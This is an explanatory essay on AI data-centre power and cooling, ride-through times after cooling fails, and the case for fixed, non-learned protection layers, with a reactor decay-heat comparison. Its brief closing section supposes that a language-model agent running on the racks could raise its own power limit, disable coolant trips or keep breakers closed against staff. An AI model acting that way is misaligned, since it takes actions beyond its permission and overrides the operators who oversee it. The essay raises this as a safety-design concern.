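# Fail-safe, non-learned control of power and cooling in AI data centres

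## How power, cooling and control are arranged in an AI data centre

An AI data centre is an industrial site that supplies electricity to many thousands of processors and removes the heat they produce. Almost all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so the cooling system must remove nearly as much energy as the power system delivers, and the computers stop if either system fails. Control equipment runs both systems. Some of it is learned, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data, as with a neural network or a language-model agent that chooses water temperatures to save energy. The rest is fixed, meaning an engineer specified its response in advance and no data changes it. Relays, thermostats and most of the short programs in industrial computers are fixed controls. The protection layer is the set of fixed controls that force equipment into a safe condition when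 a measurement crosses a limit, whatever other controllers command.

NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* is a template for sites that use the company's processors. Its example site has 110,592 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation) in 1,536 racks. One rack can draw between 198 and 330 kW, depending on the model. Analysts at NAND Research note that the older style of power distribution was good enough for racks of 10, 20 or even 50 kW. The template is a vendor's recommendation and real sites depart from it, but it shows in unusual detail which supply feeds which machine.

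### From the grid to the chip

Electricity travels at high voltage because the same power then needs less current, which reduces losses in the wires. Chips need around one volt, so the voltage is reduced in stages, with switches at every stage.

In NVIDIA's design, transmission lines at more than 100 kV end at a substation on the site, where transformers lower the voltage to 34.5 kV. The current then enters the main switchgear, which consists of heavy shared conductors (buses) and breakers, switches that open automatically when the current is too high. One bus supplies the GPU halls, and another supplies the "core", which consists of the network, storage and shared services. Transformers at the buildings then lower the voltage to 480 V. *800 VDC Architecture* (Huntington and Tu) describes the usual last steps. Power shelves inside the rack convert the 480 V alternating current to direct current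 at 54 V, and converters close to the chips lower the voltage to the level the chips need. Each rack has four feeds, any three of which can carry its full load.

A conventional data centre has one more stage, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which carries the load from batteries or a flywheel until generators take over. Designers of AI sites now often leave it out for the GPUs. NVIDIA's template has UPS units for the core network racks and indoor mechanical equipment, but not for the main GPU load. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes an Atlanta site where the GPUs have no UPS, no on-site generation and no second supply cord, and the company relies on a dependable grid connection instead. Microsoft puts availability at 99.99%, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year, and says it chose this design to reduce cost and build faster.

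Most existing AI sites still distribute alternating current along the last part of the path, but this is changing. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* describes equipment that distributes direct current at 800 V, first from power racks beside the computers (from the second half of 2026) and then from a central unit for each row (2027).

### From the chip to the outside air

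Heat leaves the chip through a cold plate, a sealed metal block with liquid running through it. ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, calls this the dominant approach for AI hardware, since air cooling has reached its practical limit at such power densities. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the newest racks accept coolant, three parts water to one part propylene glycol, at up to 45 °C and return it at about 55 °C. NVIDIA's template specifies a flow of at least 1.5 litres per minute, or 0.025 litres per second, for every kilowatt. A litre of this mixture absorbs roughly 4 kJ for each degree it warms, so at that flow the coolant warms by 1 / (0.025 × 4) = 10 °C, which matches the rise from 45 °C to 55 °C. A 330 kW rack therefore needs a continuous flow of about 500 litres per minute.

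The warm liquid runs to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), where two closed loops exchange heat through a stack of thin plates without mixing (Equinix, *The Infrastructure Behind AI*, 2026). The rack loop needs clean fluid at a controlled pressure, while the building loop is a much larger water circuit connected to a central plant. The plant releases the heat outdoors through dry coolers, which blow outside air across finned tubes, or cooling towers, which evaporate some water to reach a lower temperature. Where the outside air is too warm, chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, provide the remaining cooling. How often they are needed depends on the climate. NVIDIA's publicity gives a figure of perhaps 1% of the year in some places, but according to its more cautious planning guidance, an Arizona site would need supplementary cooling for much of the year.

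The cold plates and the heat exchanger have no moving parts and use no electricity. The cooling system needs power for the CDU pumps, the building's water pumps, the chillers' compressors, the fans in the dry coolers and in the air handlers that serve the remaining air-cooled equipment, and the sensors, motorised valves and controllers. In NVIDIA's template, the chillers run from their own 4.16 kV bus, and the central plant's pumps, coolers and controls run from 480 V. Only the part of the central plant that serves the core has a UPS. In a power cut, the water that is already chilled has to cool the GPU side until the generators start and the plant restarts automatically. The template's UPS for "indoor mechanical equipment" seems to cover the CDU pumps, which are indoors, though the public version does not itemise that equipment.

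A grid failure that stops the racks and the cooling together poses fairly little risk to the hardware, because racks without power produce almost no new heat. The risk is greater when a rack's coolant stops while it still has power. Amazon warns that servers without cooling could overheat and shut down "in a matter of minutes". The time equipment stays within limits after losing cooling is called its ride-through time.

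### The levels of control

Control engineers usually sort their equipment into levels, from the devices connected directly to the machinery up to the planning software for the whole site. The times below are typical and cover only the controller. A large valve or pump may take several more seconds to respond.

| Level | Examples | Usual response time | Fixed or learned today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device hardware | Breaker, relay, thermostat | Under 1 ms for a solid-state breaker, up to about 20 ms for a mechanical one, seconds for a thermostat | Fixed |
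| Local controller or PLC | Pump-speed control in a CDU | Milliseconds to tenths of a second | Fixed, with a few small trained models |
| Building management system | Starting and stopping chillers, alarms, isolating a leaking rack | Seconds | Fixed |
| Supervisory controller | Choosing coolant temperatures or sharing out power across the site | Seconds to minutes | Fixed rules or, increasingly, learned |

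A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged industrial computer that repeats a fixed cycle: it reads its sensors, runs a short program and sets its outputs. Much of what it runs is a standard formula, the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) loop. If *e* is the difference between the target and measured values, the output is K₁·*e* + K₂·(the sum of *e* over time) + K₃·(the rate at which *e* is changing). An engineer chooses the three constants when commissioning the plant.

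The building management system (BMS) coordinates many such machines. The levels differ more in function than in hardware, and in NVIDIA's *BMS Integration Companion Guide* the BMS may itself run on PLCs. The guide also shows how a learned supervisory controller can be added above the BMS. An AI agent calculates a better coolant temperature for a CDU and publishes it as a request. The BMS checks the request against limits on its value and rate of change, then applies or rejects it. If the agent stops communicating or sends a value outside the limits, the BMS should return to a safe default. Access rules on the message server are meant to let the agent write only in its own area.

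In the guide, NVIDIA "highly" recommends the check on limits but does not require it, so the check exists only where a contractor has built it. Agents send a heartbeat signal every ten seconds, and a BMS that relies on that signal alone cannot detect a failed agent any sooner. That delay is acceptable for a temperature target but too long for an electrical fault, which a breaker must clear in milliseconds. NVIDIA also leaves the protection of physical equipment to facility controls and electrical protections, not to its site-wide power software, which moves unused power allowance between racks and responds to emergencies on a "best-effort" basis.

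The table's right-hand column is less settled than it looks. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other government bodies, reports that some modern PLCs already run small pre-trained models. The listed uses include spotting anomalies, balancing loads and "maintaining a known safe state". The last is a protection function, and it puts a trained model at a level where engineers have generally expected fixed logic.

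### Non-learned does not mean without software

PLCs and hardwired protection are both fixed controls. A PLC runs software that was written, not trained, and a technician can read it line by line to work out what it will do for a given set of inputs. Hardwired protection has no program. When a thermostat contact opens, a coil loses its current and a switch moves. A network intruder can alter a PLC's program but not the bimetal strip in a thermostat.

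A small neural network inside a PLC counts as learned control, even if its weights never change after installation, because its behaviour came from data and not from a rule that someone wrote. The word "AI" is a poor guide to this distinction, because CISA and its partners use a legal definition broad enough to class ladder logic, the relay-style notation in which engineers commonly program PLCs, as a form of AI without machine learning. Under that definition, an operator who promised to keep "AI" out of the protection layer would have to remove the ordinary PLC programs as well.

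### Terms for failure and protection

The safe state of a machine is the condition it should take when it loses control, power or signal. For a cooling fan, that is usually full speed. A design is fail-safe if the foreseen failures lead to the safe state automatically. For example, a fan that goes to full speed when its signal wire breaks is fail-safe against broken wires. It is not fail-safe against loss of power, because it can't turn without electricity. Cooling differs from most electrical protection in this respect, because a pump needs energy to keep running, while a spring can move a breaker to its safe state, which is open.

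An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks or forces an action while a stated condition holds. A common interlock keeps a pump from starting while its inlet valve is closed. A trip is an automatic shutdown or disconnection by protection, as when a breaker opens on excess current. Engineers call a trip spurious if there was no real danger.

Redundancy means having more units than the load requires. If the load requires N units, N+1 adds one spare and 2N doubles the set. In a design from slides at Datacenter Forum, eighteen 130 kW racks transfer 95% of their heat, or 2,223 kW, to liquid. Two 1,250 kW CDUs can carry that load, so N is 2, N+1 is three CDUs and 2N is four. When only one unit is required, N+1 and 2N both mean installing two. For example, the CDU in Supermicro's *Liquid Cooling Components* has two pumps where one is enough, and a technician can replace either while the other runs.

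Spare units help only if they do not all fail together. A common-cause failure is one cause that disables several redundant parts at once, and controls are a frequent source of it. Stein and Gill (2018), two engineers who design data-centre cooling, describe halls in which one central controller runs the PID loop for air pressure and sends the same speed command to every air handler. If that controller sends a command of zero, all the fans stop, including the spares. In the engineers' experience, poor controls have caused more major cooling failures than broken machinery. This is a professional judgement without a published count to support it, but they were not considering learned controllers, so it is a warning that fixed control can also be done badly.

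### People, equipment and computation

Protection in a data centre should keep people from harm, keep equipment from damage and keep the computation running. One action often serves all three aims, but when it doesn't, the designer has to choose between them.

Huntington and Tu divide the new 800 V supply into zones with different priorities. In the upstream part, where only qualified electricians have access, a monitor that detects weakening insulation may raise an alarm and leave the power on so that the computers keep working. At the rack, where technicians plug and unplug cables, the priority is to cut the power fast. An interlock keeps an upstream switch open until the plug is fully in and locked. When someone pulls the release, the switch opens before the plug comes free. The power also cuts out if the connection works loose, which protects the technician but stops whatever the rack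 was computing.

Shutting down equipment after a coolant leak limits damage but interrupts computation. NVIDIA's instructions for Mission Control, its software for running clusters, call for a wider shutdown when a leak affects more equipment. If the leak is inside one compute tray, that tray's controller starts a shutdown timer and the other trays keep running. If the building management system finds a leak at rack level, it opens every breaker that feeds the rack and closes the coolant valves in both directions. For a leak at row level, it cuts power to all the racks in the row and stops the row's coolant distribution unit. In a row of eight racks with 72 GPUs each, one wet sensor cable could halt 576 GPUs. If staff conclude that the sensor is faulty, the instructions call for an on-site inspection and no automatic shutdown.

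Protecting equipment can also conflict with protecting people. Full speed is the safe state for a fan when the danger is overheating chips, but in a fire the same fan spreads smoke, so fire alarms commonly stop it.

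## How fast heat builds up when cooling stops

A protection layer has to act before the equipment reaches its temperature limit. The time available follows from a short calculation, because any heat that the cooling system fails to carry away warms the equipment:

rate of temperature rise = (heat in − heat out) / heat capacity

Heat capacity is the energy needed to warm an object by one kelvin (K), which is the same change as one degree Celsius. Warming one kilogram of material by 1 K takes about 1 kJ for air, 4 kJ for rack coolant and 0.4 kJ for copper.

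*Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026), a paper on sharing coolant between racks, applies a heat balance to a liquid-cooled rack. Heat leaves the rack in the coolant and, passively, through the chassis walls into the room. The heat capacity includes everything the heat can reach: the chips, heat spreaders, cold plates, copper pipework and water in the loop. If nothing carries heat away, the time left before the rack reaches its temperature limit is the heat capacity times the remaining temperature margin, divided by the heat input.

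### A hall, a rack and a chip

The table applies the formula at three scales. It assumes that no heat escapes and that only the listed material absorbs any.

| What loses cooling | Heat input | What absorbs the heat | Heat capacity | Rate of rise | Time to warm by 10 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled hall | 1,000 kW | 1,000 m³ of air (1,200 kg) | 1,200 kJ/K | 0.8 K/s | 12 s |
| Liquid-cooled rack, coolant still circulating | 120 kW | 100 kg of coolant | 400 kJ/K | 0.3 K/s | 33 s |
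| Chip, coolant stationary | 1 kW | 0.5 kg copper cold plate | 0.19 kJ/K | 5 K/s | 2 s |

Real halls warm more slowly than 0.8 K a second because the equipment in them absorbs heat as well as the air. *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage* (Lin, Zhang and VanGilder, 2013), written for the equipment maker Schneider Electric, models a 400 kW hall with about 2,900 cubic metres of air. If only that air stored heat, it would warm by 7 K a minute, which fits the paper's estimate that a room without cooling could easily warm by 5 °C a minute or more at first. But the hall also holds a hundred racks of 545 kg each. If the racks have the specific heat of steel, they can store about eight times as much heat as the air, and if they warmed evenly with it, the rate would fall below 1 K a minute. In practice the racks warm more slowly than the air, so the true rate starts near 7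 K a minute and drops towards the lower rate. In a smaller room modelled in the same paper, the average temperature rose by 4 °C in the first 30 seconds and by less than 3 °C between the first minute and the fifth. By the fifth minute every part of the room was too hot, and the cold aisles were hotter than the hot aisles because the racks were drawing in their own exhaust.

Those racks drew only a few kilowatts each. Liquid cooling keeps most of the heat out of the air, but the remainder is still large by 2013 standards. Lenovo lists 118 kW of liquid-cooled power and 18 kW of air-cooled power for its version of NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack. The air-cooled share is more than four times the total load of an average rack in the 400 kW hall.

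The 118 kW that goes to liquid is close to the heat load of the rack in the table. If the rack's CDU pumps keep running but the building's water loop stops taking heat away, the coolant warms on every pass. At NVIDIA's minimum flow of 3 litres a second, 100 litres of coolant go round in about 33 seconds and gain 10 K each time, which is again 0.3 K a second. Vertiv, which sells backup power equipment, warns in a sales brief of a 10 °C rise in under 30 seconds. That figure is not a measurement, but the arithmetic supports it.

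The amount of warming that chips can tolerate depends on their starting temperature. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) estimates that NVIDIA's 1,800 W Rubin GPU runs at 85–90 °C on 45 °C coolant. The GPU throttles at 105 °C, slowing its clock to produce less heat, and the paper estimates that the coolant can reach about 60 °C before this happens. That leaves a margin of 15 K, which lasts 50 seconds if the coolant warms at 0.3 K a second. A 330 kW rack with the same 100 kg of coolant would use up the margin in 18 seconds. The metal in the rack would absorb some heat and lengthen both times somewhat.

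A chip whose coolant stops moving has far less time. With the half-kilogram plate assumed in the table, a 1 kW chip would gain 50 K in ten seconds and would go from 85–90 °C to its throttling point in three or four seconds. The Rubin GPU would reach its throttling point in about two. Fifty grams of coolant trapped in the plate would roughly double these times. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* warns that a powerful chip can reach its limit in under a second after the pumps lose power. The Rubin GPU would heat up that fast only if the heat capacity were no more than about 0.1 kJ/K and the flow stopped at once. Pumps usually take a moment to run down, so the claim is possible but pessimistic.

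### Measured ride-through times

Measurements for the current generation of AI racks are missing. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research proposals due in December 2025, states that there is no published data on the acceptable rate of temperature rise when liquid cooling for high-density processors fails. The project was to start in April 2026 at the earliest, and one of its tasks is to find out how quickly a pump's flow declines after the power fails.

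The closest experiment used much weaker chips. In *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (2017), Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia switched off both coolant pumps on a rack of 14 servers and timed how long the processors ran before they throttled. A 160 W processor at full load lasted 23 seconds with coolant set to 45 °C and 34 seconds at 20 °C. At a quarter of full load the times were 56 and 82 seconds, and an idle processor lasted five to six minutes. Load therefore mattered much more than coolant temperature, which is a problem for AI training because operators try to keep every chip busy. The processors also leaked more current as they heated up, which raised their power by 6% before throttling at full load with 45 °C coolant, so the heat input in the formula grows a little as the chip warms.

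At full load, that processor produced about 3.7 kJ in its 23 seconds. If a 1 kW chip and its cold plate could absorb only that much heat before throttling, the chip would throttle in under four seconds, which is close to the estimate from the copper plate. Newer cold plates may be heavier and the temperature limits differ, so the agreement is only a rough check. Still, it suggests that the "order of 30 seconds" often given for liquid-cooled servers is too long for a modern GPU when the flow stops completely. A partial failure is less severe. When the experimenters stopped one of the two pumps, about 68% of the flow continued, and ASHRAE notes that earlier studies found that a full pump failure affects the time to throttling much more.

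Older expectations about how long a data centre can tolerate a cooling failure came from air cooling. Slides from Uptime Institute's *COOLERCHIPS Kickoff meeting* (2023) describe such failures as tolerable for "minutes rather than seconds". ASHRAE gives a similar range for air-cooled halls, at least one minute and often several. It is concerned that designers sized much of the existing backup equipment for that interval, and expects that in many cases this equipment will not protect liquid-cooled systems.

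*Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) reports a test in which the engineering consultancy Cundall compared its simulation with measurements from a real building during a live loss of mains power in October 2025. The simulated and measured water temperatures at the cold-water tanks agreed to within 0.2 °C. This is good evidence for the model of the building's water loop, but the test did not cover what happens inside a rack. In a separate simulation of a site with neither tanks nor backup power for its pumps, temperatures passed ASHRAE's limits within seconds.

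### How much of that time a controller can use

A sensor has to warm up before it registers a problem, the controller has to react, and a pump or valve has to move. Valves have to open gradually, because a sudden change of flow in a shared loop can cause a pressure surge that exceeds the pipes' rating. When a chip has four seconds, only circuits on the chip or its board can be relied on to act in time. A local controller can protect a rack that has 20 to 50 seconds, while a building management system has a comfortable margin only at the scale of a hall or a large water loop. The ten seconds between an AI agent's heartbeats would use up a fifth to a half of the rack's time.

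Moving the computation elsewhere is slower still. Data Center Dynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory* reports that ASHRAE advises operators to prepare to migrate their workloads within the shortest time to throttling. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) treats migration as useful for keeping a service running but too slow to protect the chips. In its example, a 25 kg, 5 kW module warms by 0.4 K a second and uses up a 25 K margin in about a minute. The paper nevertheless calls for hardware to cut the power within a few seconds at most. The same calculation applies on the ground, and the short deadline makes sense there too, since a chip heats up faster than the module's average.

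Most processors throttle or shut themselves down when they overheat. This fixed protection is why a cooling failure usually interrupts computing without damaging the chips. Vertiv notes that memory, power regulators and storage may lack equivalent protection and can keep heating up after the processor has stopped.

### Backup power for pumps, and tanks of cold water

Keeping the pumps running is the first way to gain time. A running pump spreads the chip's heat through the coolant in the whole loop, which raises the available heat capacity from less than one kilojoule per kelvin to hundreds. If the building's pumps run too, the water in its pipes adds more heat capacity. ASHRAE notes that operators usually do not connect pumps and chillers to the UPS, an arrangement that suited air-cooled halls.

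The pumps may need this support even when the grid has not failed. According to Vertiv, a short voltage dip of 10–15% can trip a pump's speed drive or release the magnetic switch that feeds its motor. Computers can keep running through the same dip, so they continue to produce heat after the cooling has stopped.

A tank of chilled water can then carry the load until the cooling plant is running again. The required volume comes from the same heat balance. A load of 1 MW for 10 minutes releases

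1,000 kW × 600 s = 600,000 kJ.

Each kilogram of water absorbs 4.18 kJ per kelvin, or 41.8 kJ if it warms by 10 K. The tank therefore needs 600,000 / 41.8 ≈ 14,400 kg of water, a little over 14 cubic metres. At the same rate a 100 MW site needs about 1,400 cubic metres, more than half an Olympic swimming pool.

In a real tank, returning warm water mixes with the cold water and makes some of it too warm to use. Lin and colleagues recommend a distributor that slows the incoming flow to limit this mixing. The pipes and the room also absorb some heat. In Lin and colleagues' model, a 400 kW hall needed 4.9 cubic metres of storage to get through a 12-minute chiller restart. A 1,200 kW hall needed 26.5, more than five times as much, because the heat tripled while the room absorbed about the same amount.

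Storage tanks and backup power for pumps depend on each other. When Lin and colleagues modelled a storage tank but left the fans and pumps off the UPS, the tank made no difference during the minute before the generator started, because nothing was moving the water. Putting the fans and pumps on the UPS removed that first temperature peak but not the second, which came while the chiller was restarting. The hall stayed within its limits throughout only when they combined all their measures, including a faster chiller. In Cundall's simulations, UPS power for the pumps and fans delayed the temperature rise, but tanks brought the largest improvement.

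The tank's position also matters, because a tank on the building's loop cannot cool a rack whose CDU pumps have stopped. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) recommends tanks on both the rack loop and the building loop. The company sells cooling equipment, but the heat balance supports its advice.

### Why chillers restart slowly

A chiller can lose its controls in a power cut of only 5 milliseconds, a quarter of one cycle of a 50 Hz supply. When power returns, its controller reboots and, to prevent damage, checks the compressor, oil system and water system before starting the compressor. According to Lin and colleagues, a restart usually takes 10 to 15 minutes, or 4 to 5 minutes for quick-start models. The chiller may have to restart twice, because the switch back from generator to grid can interrupt the supply for a further 0.1 to 1 second.

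Hot water can prolong the outage. Wild describes cases in Sydney in which the chillers restarted but shut down again within minutes. The water returning from the computers had become so hot that it raised the pressure too far in the chillers' evaporators, where the refrigerant absorbs heat. A tank that keeps the return water cooler therefore makes a restart more likely to succeed.

A dry cooler has only fans and pumps to restart. The price is warmer coolant, so the chips start closer to their limit.

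### Why reactor fuel goes on heating

If cooling does not return in time, a data centre can stop its computers from producing more heat by cutting their power. A little electrical energy remains in capacitors. In an example from *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, this is 800 J, which is enough to damage a connector but would warm 100 kg of coolant by less than a hundredth of a degree.

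A nuclear reactor has no such switch. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the atoms left over from earlier fissions are radioactive and release heat as they decay. This decay heat accounts for about 7% of the energy of fission, according to the US Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), and its size after shutdown depends on how hard and how long the reactor has been running. Engineers often estimate it with the Way–Wigner approximation:

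P / P₀ = 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, with both times in seconds. After a year of operation, T is about 31.5 million seconds. One hour after shutdown, the first term in the brackets is 3,600^(−0.2) = 0.194 and the second is 0.032. Multiplying their difference by 0.0622 gives 0.010, so the decay heat is 1% of the power before shutdown.

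The next table gives results for a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 MW. The last column assumes the water is already at 100 °C and atmospheric pressure, where boiling away one kilogram takes 2,257 kJ.

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat | Water boiled off at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 181 MW | 290 tonnes an hour |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW | 48 tonnes an hour |
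| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW | 21 tonnes an hour |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 7 MW | 11 tonnes an hour |

The decay heat released over the first day equals the heat from nearly nine minutes of operation at full power and could boil away about 690 tonnes of water. It declines slowly because the fuel contains many isotopes with very different half-lives, and the longer-lived ones keep releasing heat after the short-lived ones have decayed.

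The formula is approximate and may be misnamed. Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* notes that neither of the papers usually cited for it seems to contain it, and that published versions use different values for the constant. Argonne expects such formulas to overstate the heat, by a factor of two at most, and considers them useful mainly for the first few days. One second is at the limit of the formula's range, but the value there agrees with the 6–7% that the engineer Touran (2011) gives for the moment after shutdown. For more precise work, the standard ISO 10645, which ISO (2022) revised using newer data, has separate curves for the main isotopes of uranium and plutonium. These curves are based on measurements and, at longer times, also on simulations.

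"Off" is therefore a safe state for a server but not for a reactor. Opening the breaker ends the danger to an overheating rack, and nothing else has to work afterwards. A reactor's protection layer has to stop the chain reaction and then keep water on the fuel for days, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima showed. A data centre that shuts down unnecessarily loses some computing time, whereas a reactor that trips unnecessarily stops generating electricity just as it begins to depend on pumps, or on gravity and natural circulation, to remove 181 MW of heat.

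## The case for keeping protection non-learned, and the objections to it

The short times in the previous section rule out slow controllers but not learned ones, since a small neural network can turn sensor readings into a command in under a millisecond, long before a pump can change speed. The case for fixed protection depends instead on whether engineers can know in advance what a controller will do in an emergency, and on what else might fail at the same moment. This case is strongest for the final trip that shuts equipment down and weaker for early fault detection, where learned methods have an advantage.

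### Emergencies are rare in the data

A learned controller in a well-run data centre has few emergencies to train on. If a site records its sensor readings once a second and loses cooling twice a year, for a minute each time, 120 of its roughly 31.5 million readings a year would come from an emergency. A model that gave the wrong command only for those 120 would still be right 99.9996% of the time.

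A model cannot learn what is missing from its training data, and it learns the rest imperfectly. Further training can make this worse, because a model that sees more and more normal operation may give common conditions too much weight and overlook extreme but critical ones. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) discuss this problem in TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). CISA also lists safety-related edge cases among the data that industrial operators find hard to capture.

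Operators can create some of the missing examples in simulation, or by switching off the pumps on a test rack. This helps with failures someone has foreseen. But a simulator contains its builders' assumptions about how the plant fails, so training in it gives no evidence about failures they didn't think of.

A fixed rule can also fail in an emergency that the engineer who wrote it had never seen. For example, a rule that cuts a rack's power when the coolant leaving it reaches 60 °C assumes that the coolant is moving. If the pump stops, the hot liquid stays in the cold plates and the sensor in the pipe keeps reading a normal temperature, so the power stays on and the chips overheat.

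Testing alone cannot show that a protection controller is reliable enough, whether or not it is learned. To show with 95% confidence that protection fails in fewer than one emergency in 1,000, an operator would need about 3,000 independent emergencies without a failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A site with two emergencies a year would take 1,500 years to reach that number.

With a fixed rule, engineers need not depend on such a count. Fixed rules do contain wrong assumptions, but people can find and correct them more easily. Engineers can read the rule's assumption, ask when it would be false, and add a switch that trips the rack when the flow stops. In a network, the equivalent assumption is spread over thousands or millions of weights. TR 5469 adds that training examples meant to correct the response to one hazard can change the response to others, whereas engineers usually design conventional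 safeguards so that they don't interfere with each other.

### What engineers can check

A protective trip can be small enough to test completely. For example, a trip might open a breaker when at least two of three temperature switches have operated. Each switch has two positions, so there are eight cases, and a technician can try them all in a few minutes. Adding a reset button and a memory of earlier trips raises the number to 32. Twenty analogue sensors with 4,096 levels each have about 10⁷² possible combinations, which is too many to test.

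Whether the inputs can be tested separately matters more than how many there are. A conventional program that compares each of the twenty readings with its own limit faces the same 10⁷² combinations. But each comparison works separately, so 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 tests cover all the comparisons, and a few more cover the logic that combines the results. A typical network mixes all its inputs, so they can't be tested separately. Mathematical methods can prove some properties of some networks, mostly small ones, so the difference is one of degree.

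Even a complete check compares the program only with its specification, not with the plant, so a two-out-of-three trip with its limit set 20 °C too high would pass all eight tests. Many fixed programs are also long, and a PLC program with timers, stored states and years of additions may be impossible to test exhaustively. The argument from exhaustive testing therefore supports keeping protection programs short, which takes more than leaving out learned components.

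Safety engineers normally set a target for the probability of failure on demand, the chance that protection does not act when needed. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), states that no method exists to quantify this kind of probability for an AI component. The regulators also doubt that testing alone could give significant assurance, because an AI component has too many internal states.

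Conventional software also lacks a measured failure rate. IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electrical or electronic equipment, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is a draft of its third edition. According to the draft, nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, which include programming mistakes. Engineers may instead claim that they have met the target if they have met all the standard's requirements. The advantage of conventional software is thus decades of experience with practices that prevent mistakes. Relays and switches do have measured failure rates, which is a reason to prefer them for the last trip.

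Data can still help engineers choose a limit. TR 5469 allows developers to treat a model as ordinary software if they can analyse and verify what it has learned. An engineer could fit a straight line to records of coolant temperature and pump speed, check the slope against the heat balance, and write the result into a PLC as a fixed rule.

### Limits that an auditor can read

An auditor can check a one-line rule such as "trip at 60 °C" against the manufacturer's limit and confirm a year later that it has not changed. The nuclear regulators point out that reactor operators can memorise their logic circuits and readily notice when one misbehaves. A learned model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. TR 5469 gives the examples of a change of season and a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. Some tools try to explain a model's decisions, but CISA considers it an open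 question whether they are adequate for industrial control.

A fixed trip setting can stop protecting the equipment when the plant changes. Suppose a trip starts the backup pump when the coolant is 10 K below its limit. For the 120 kW rack in the previous section, that leaves 33 seconds before the coolant reaches the limit. For a 330 kW rack with the same amount of coolant, it leaves 12 seconds. If the backup pump needs 20 seconds to reach full flow, the trip protects the old rack but not the new one. The program is unchanged, so an auditor who reads only the program will find nothing wrong.

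Fast changes in load can cause the opposite error. During AI training, a rack's power can rise and fall within seconds as its processors alternate between computing and exchanging data. A trip meant to catch cooling failures early might act when the coolant warms faster than 0.15 K a second. If the load jumps from 40 to 120 kW while the cooling system is still removing 40 kW, the coolant warms by (120 − 40) / 400 = 0.2 K a second, and the trip shuts down a rack whose cooling works.

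Fixed logic can handle this too. A two-second swing warms the coolant by only 0.4 K, and a rule that trips only after the temperature has risen for five seconds will ignore it. This delay uses up five of the 33 seconds. Alternatively, the program can subtract the heat carried away by the coolant from the rack's measured electrical power and trip when the difference stays too large. That limit follows the load, and an auditor can still read the formula.

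Old thresholds can therefore be dangerous, and an operator has to recalculate them whenever the hardware or workload changes. Learned protection would not remove this work. A model trained on 120 kW racks would need new data, training and tests before anyone could rely on it with 330 kW racks.

### Shared causes of failure

Protection is useful only if it still works when the controller above it has failed. Suppose the controller and the protection each fail in one emergency out of 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together in one out of 10,000. Now suppose that one tenth of each one's failures come from a cause they share. The chance that both fail becomes

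0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011,

which is eleven times higher. Almost all of it comes from the shared part, so improving either system on its own does little.

Learned protection beneath a learned controller could easily fail for the same reasons as the controller. Both might come from the same supplier and be trained on the same records, with the same rare events missing. The nuclear regulators warn that one AI system installed at several reactor sites could cause a common failure across them. A bimetal thermostat fails for different reasons, such as corroded contacts.

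But a fixed program's independence from the learned controller comes mainly from separate sensors, wiring and power, although the difference in method adds to it. If both read the same sensor, over the same network and on the same power supply, a failure in any of the three can disable both. In the halls that Stein and Gill describe, one fixed controller could stop every fan, including the spares.

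A learned controller can also weaken a plant's protection without sharing any parts with the protection system. In an example from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, an AI system analyses maintenance records and recommends less work on a reactor's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the reactor's protection has to act more often. If protection fails once in 1,000 demands, going from one demand a year to ten raises the expected failure rate from once in 1,000 years to once in 100 years. The same could happen with cooling if a learned controller ran the coolant closer to its limit to save energy.

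The most durable objection to adding layers of protection is that each layer adds failures of its own. If any one of several devices can shut down a rack, their spurious trips add up. At NVIDIA's example site of 1,536 racks, a device that tripped each rack without cause once in 100 years would stop about 15 racks a year. Large training jobs run in step across many racks, so the loss of one can interrupt the others. Two-out-of-three voting makes spurious trips rarer, but it needs more sensors and wiring, which need maintenance and can also fail.

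This objection has no general reply, so an operator has to compare the damage a trip would prevent with the computing time it would waste. The comparison favours simple layers over complicated ones. IEC's draft lets engineers omit some requirements for low-complexity systems with dependable field experience, while CISA warns that adding AI to an industrial network inevitably creates new ways to fail.

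### An AI system and its own power supply

In most industrial plants, the load cannot act on the controls, but in an AI data centre it may be able to. If a language-model agent runs on the racks and has access to the building management system, it could in principle raise its own power limit, disable a coolant trip or keep a breaker closed when staff want to open it.

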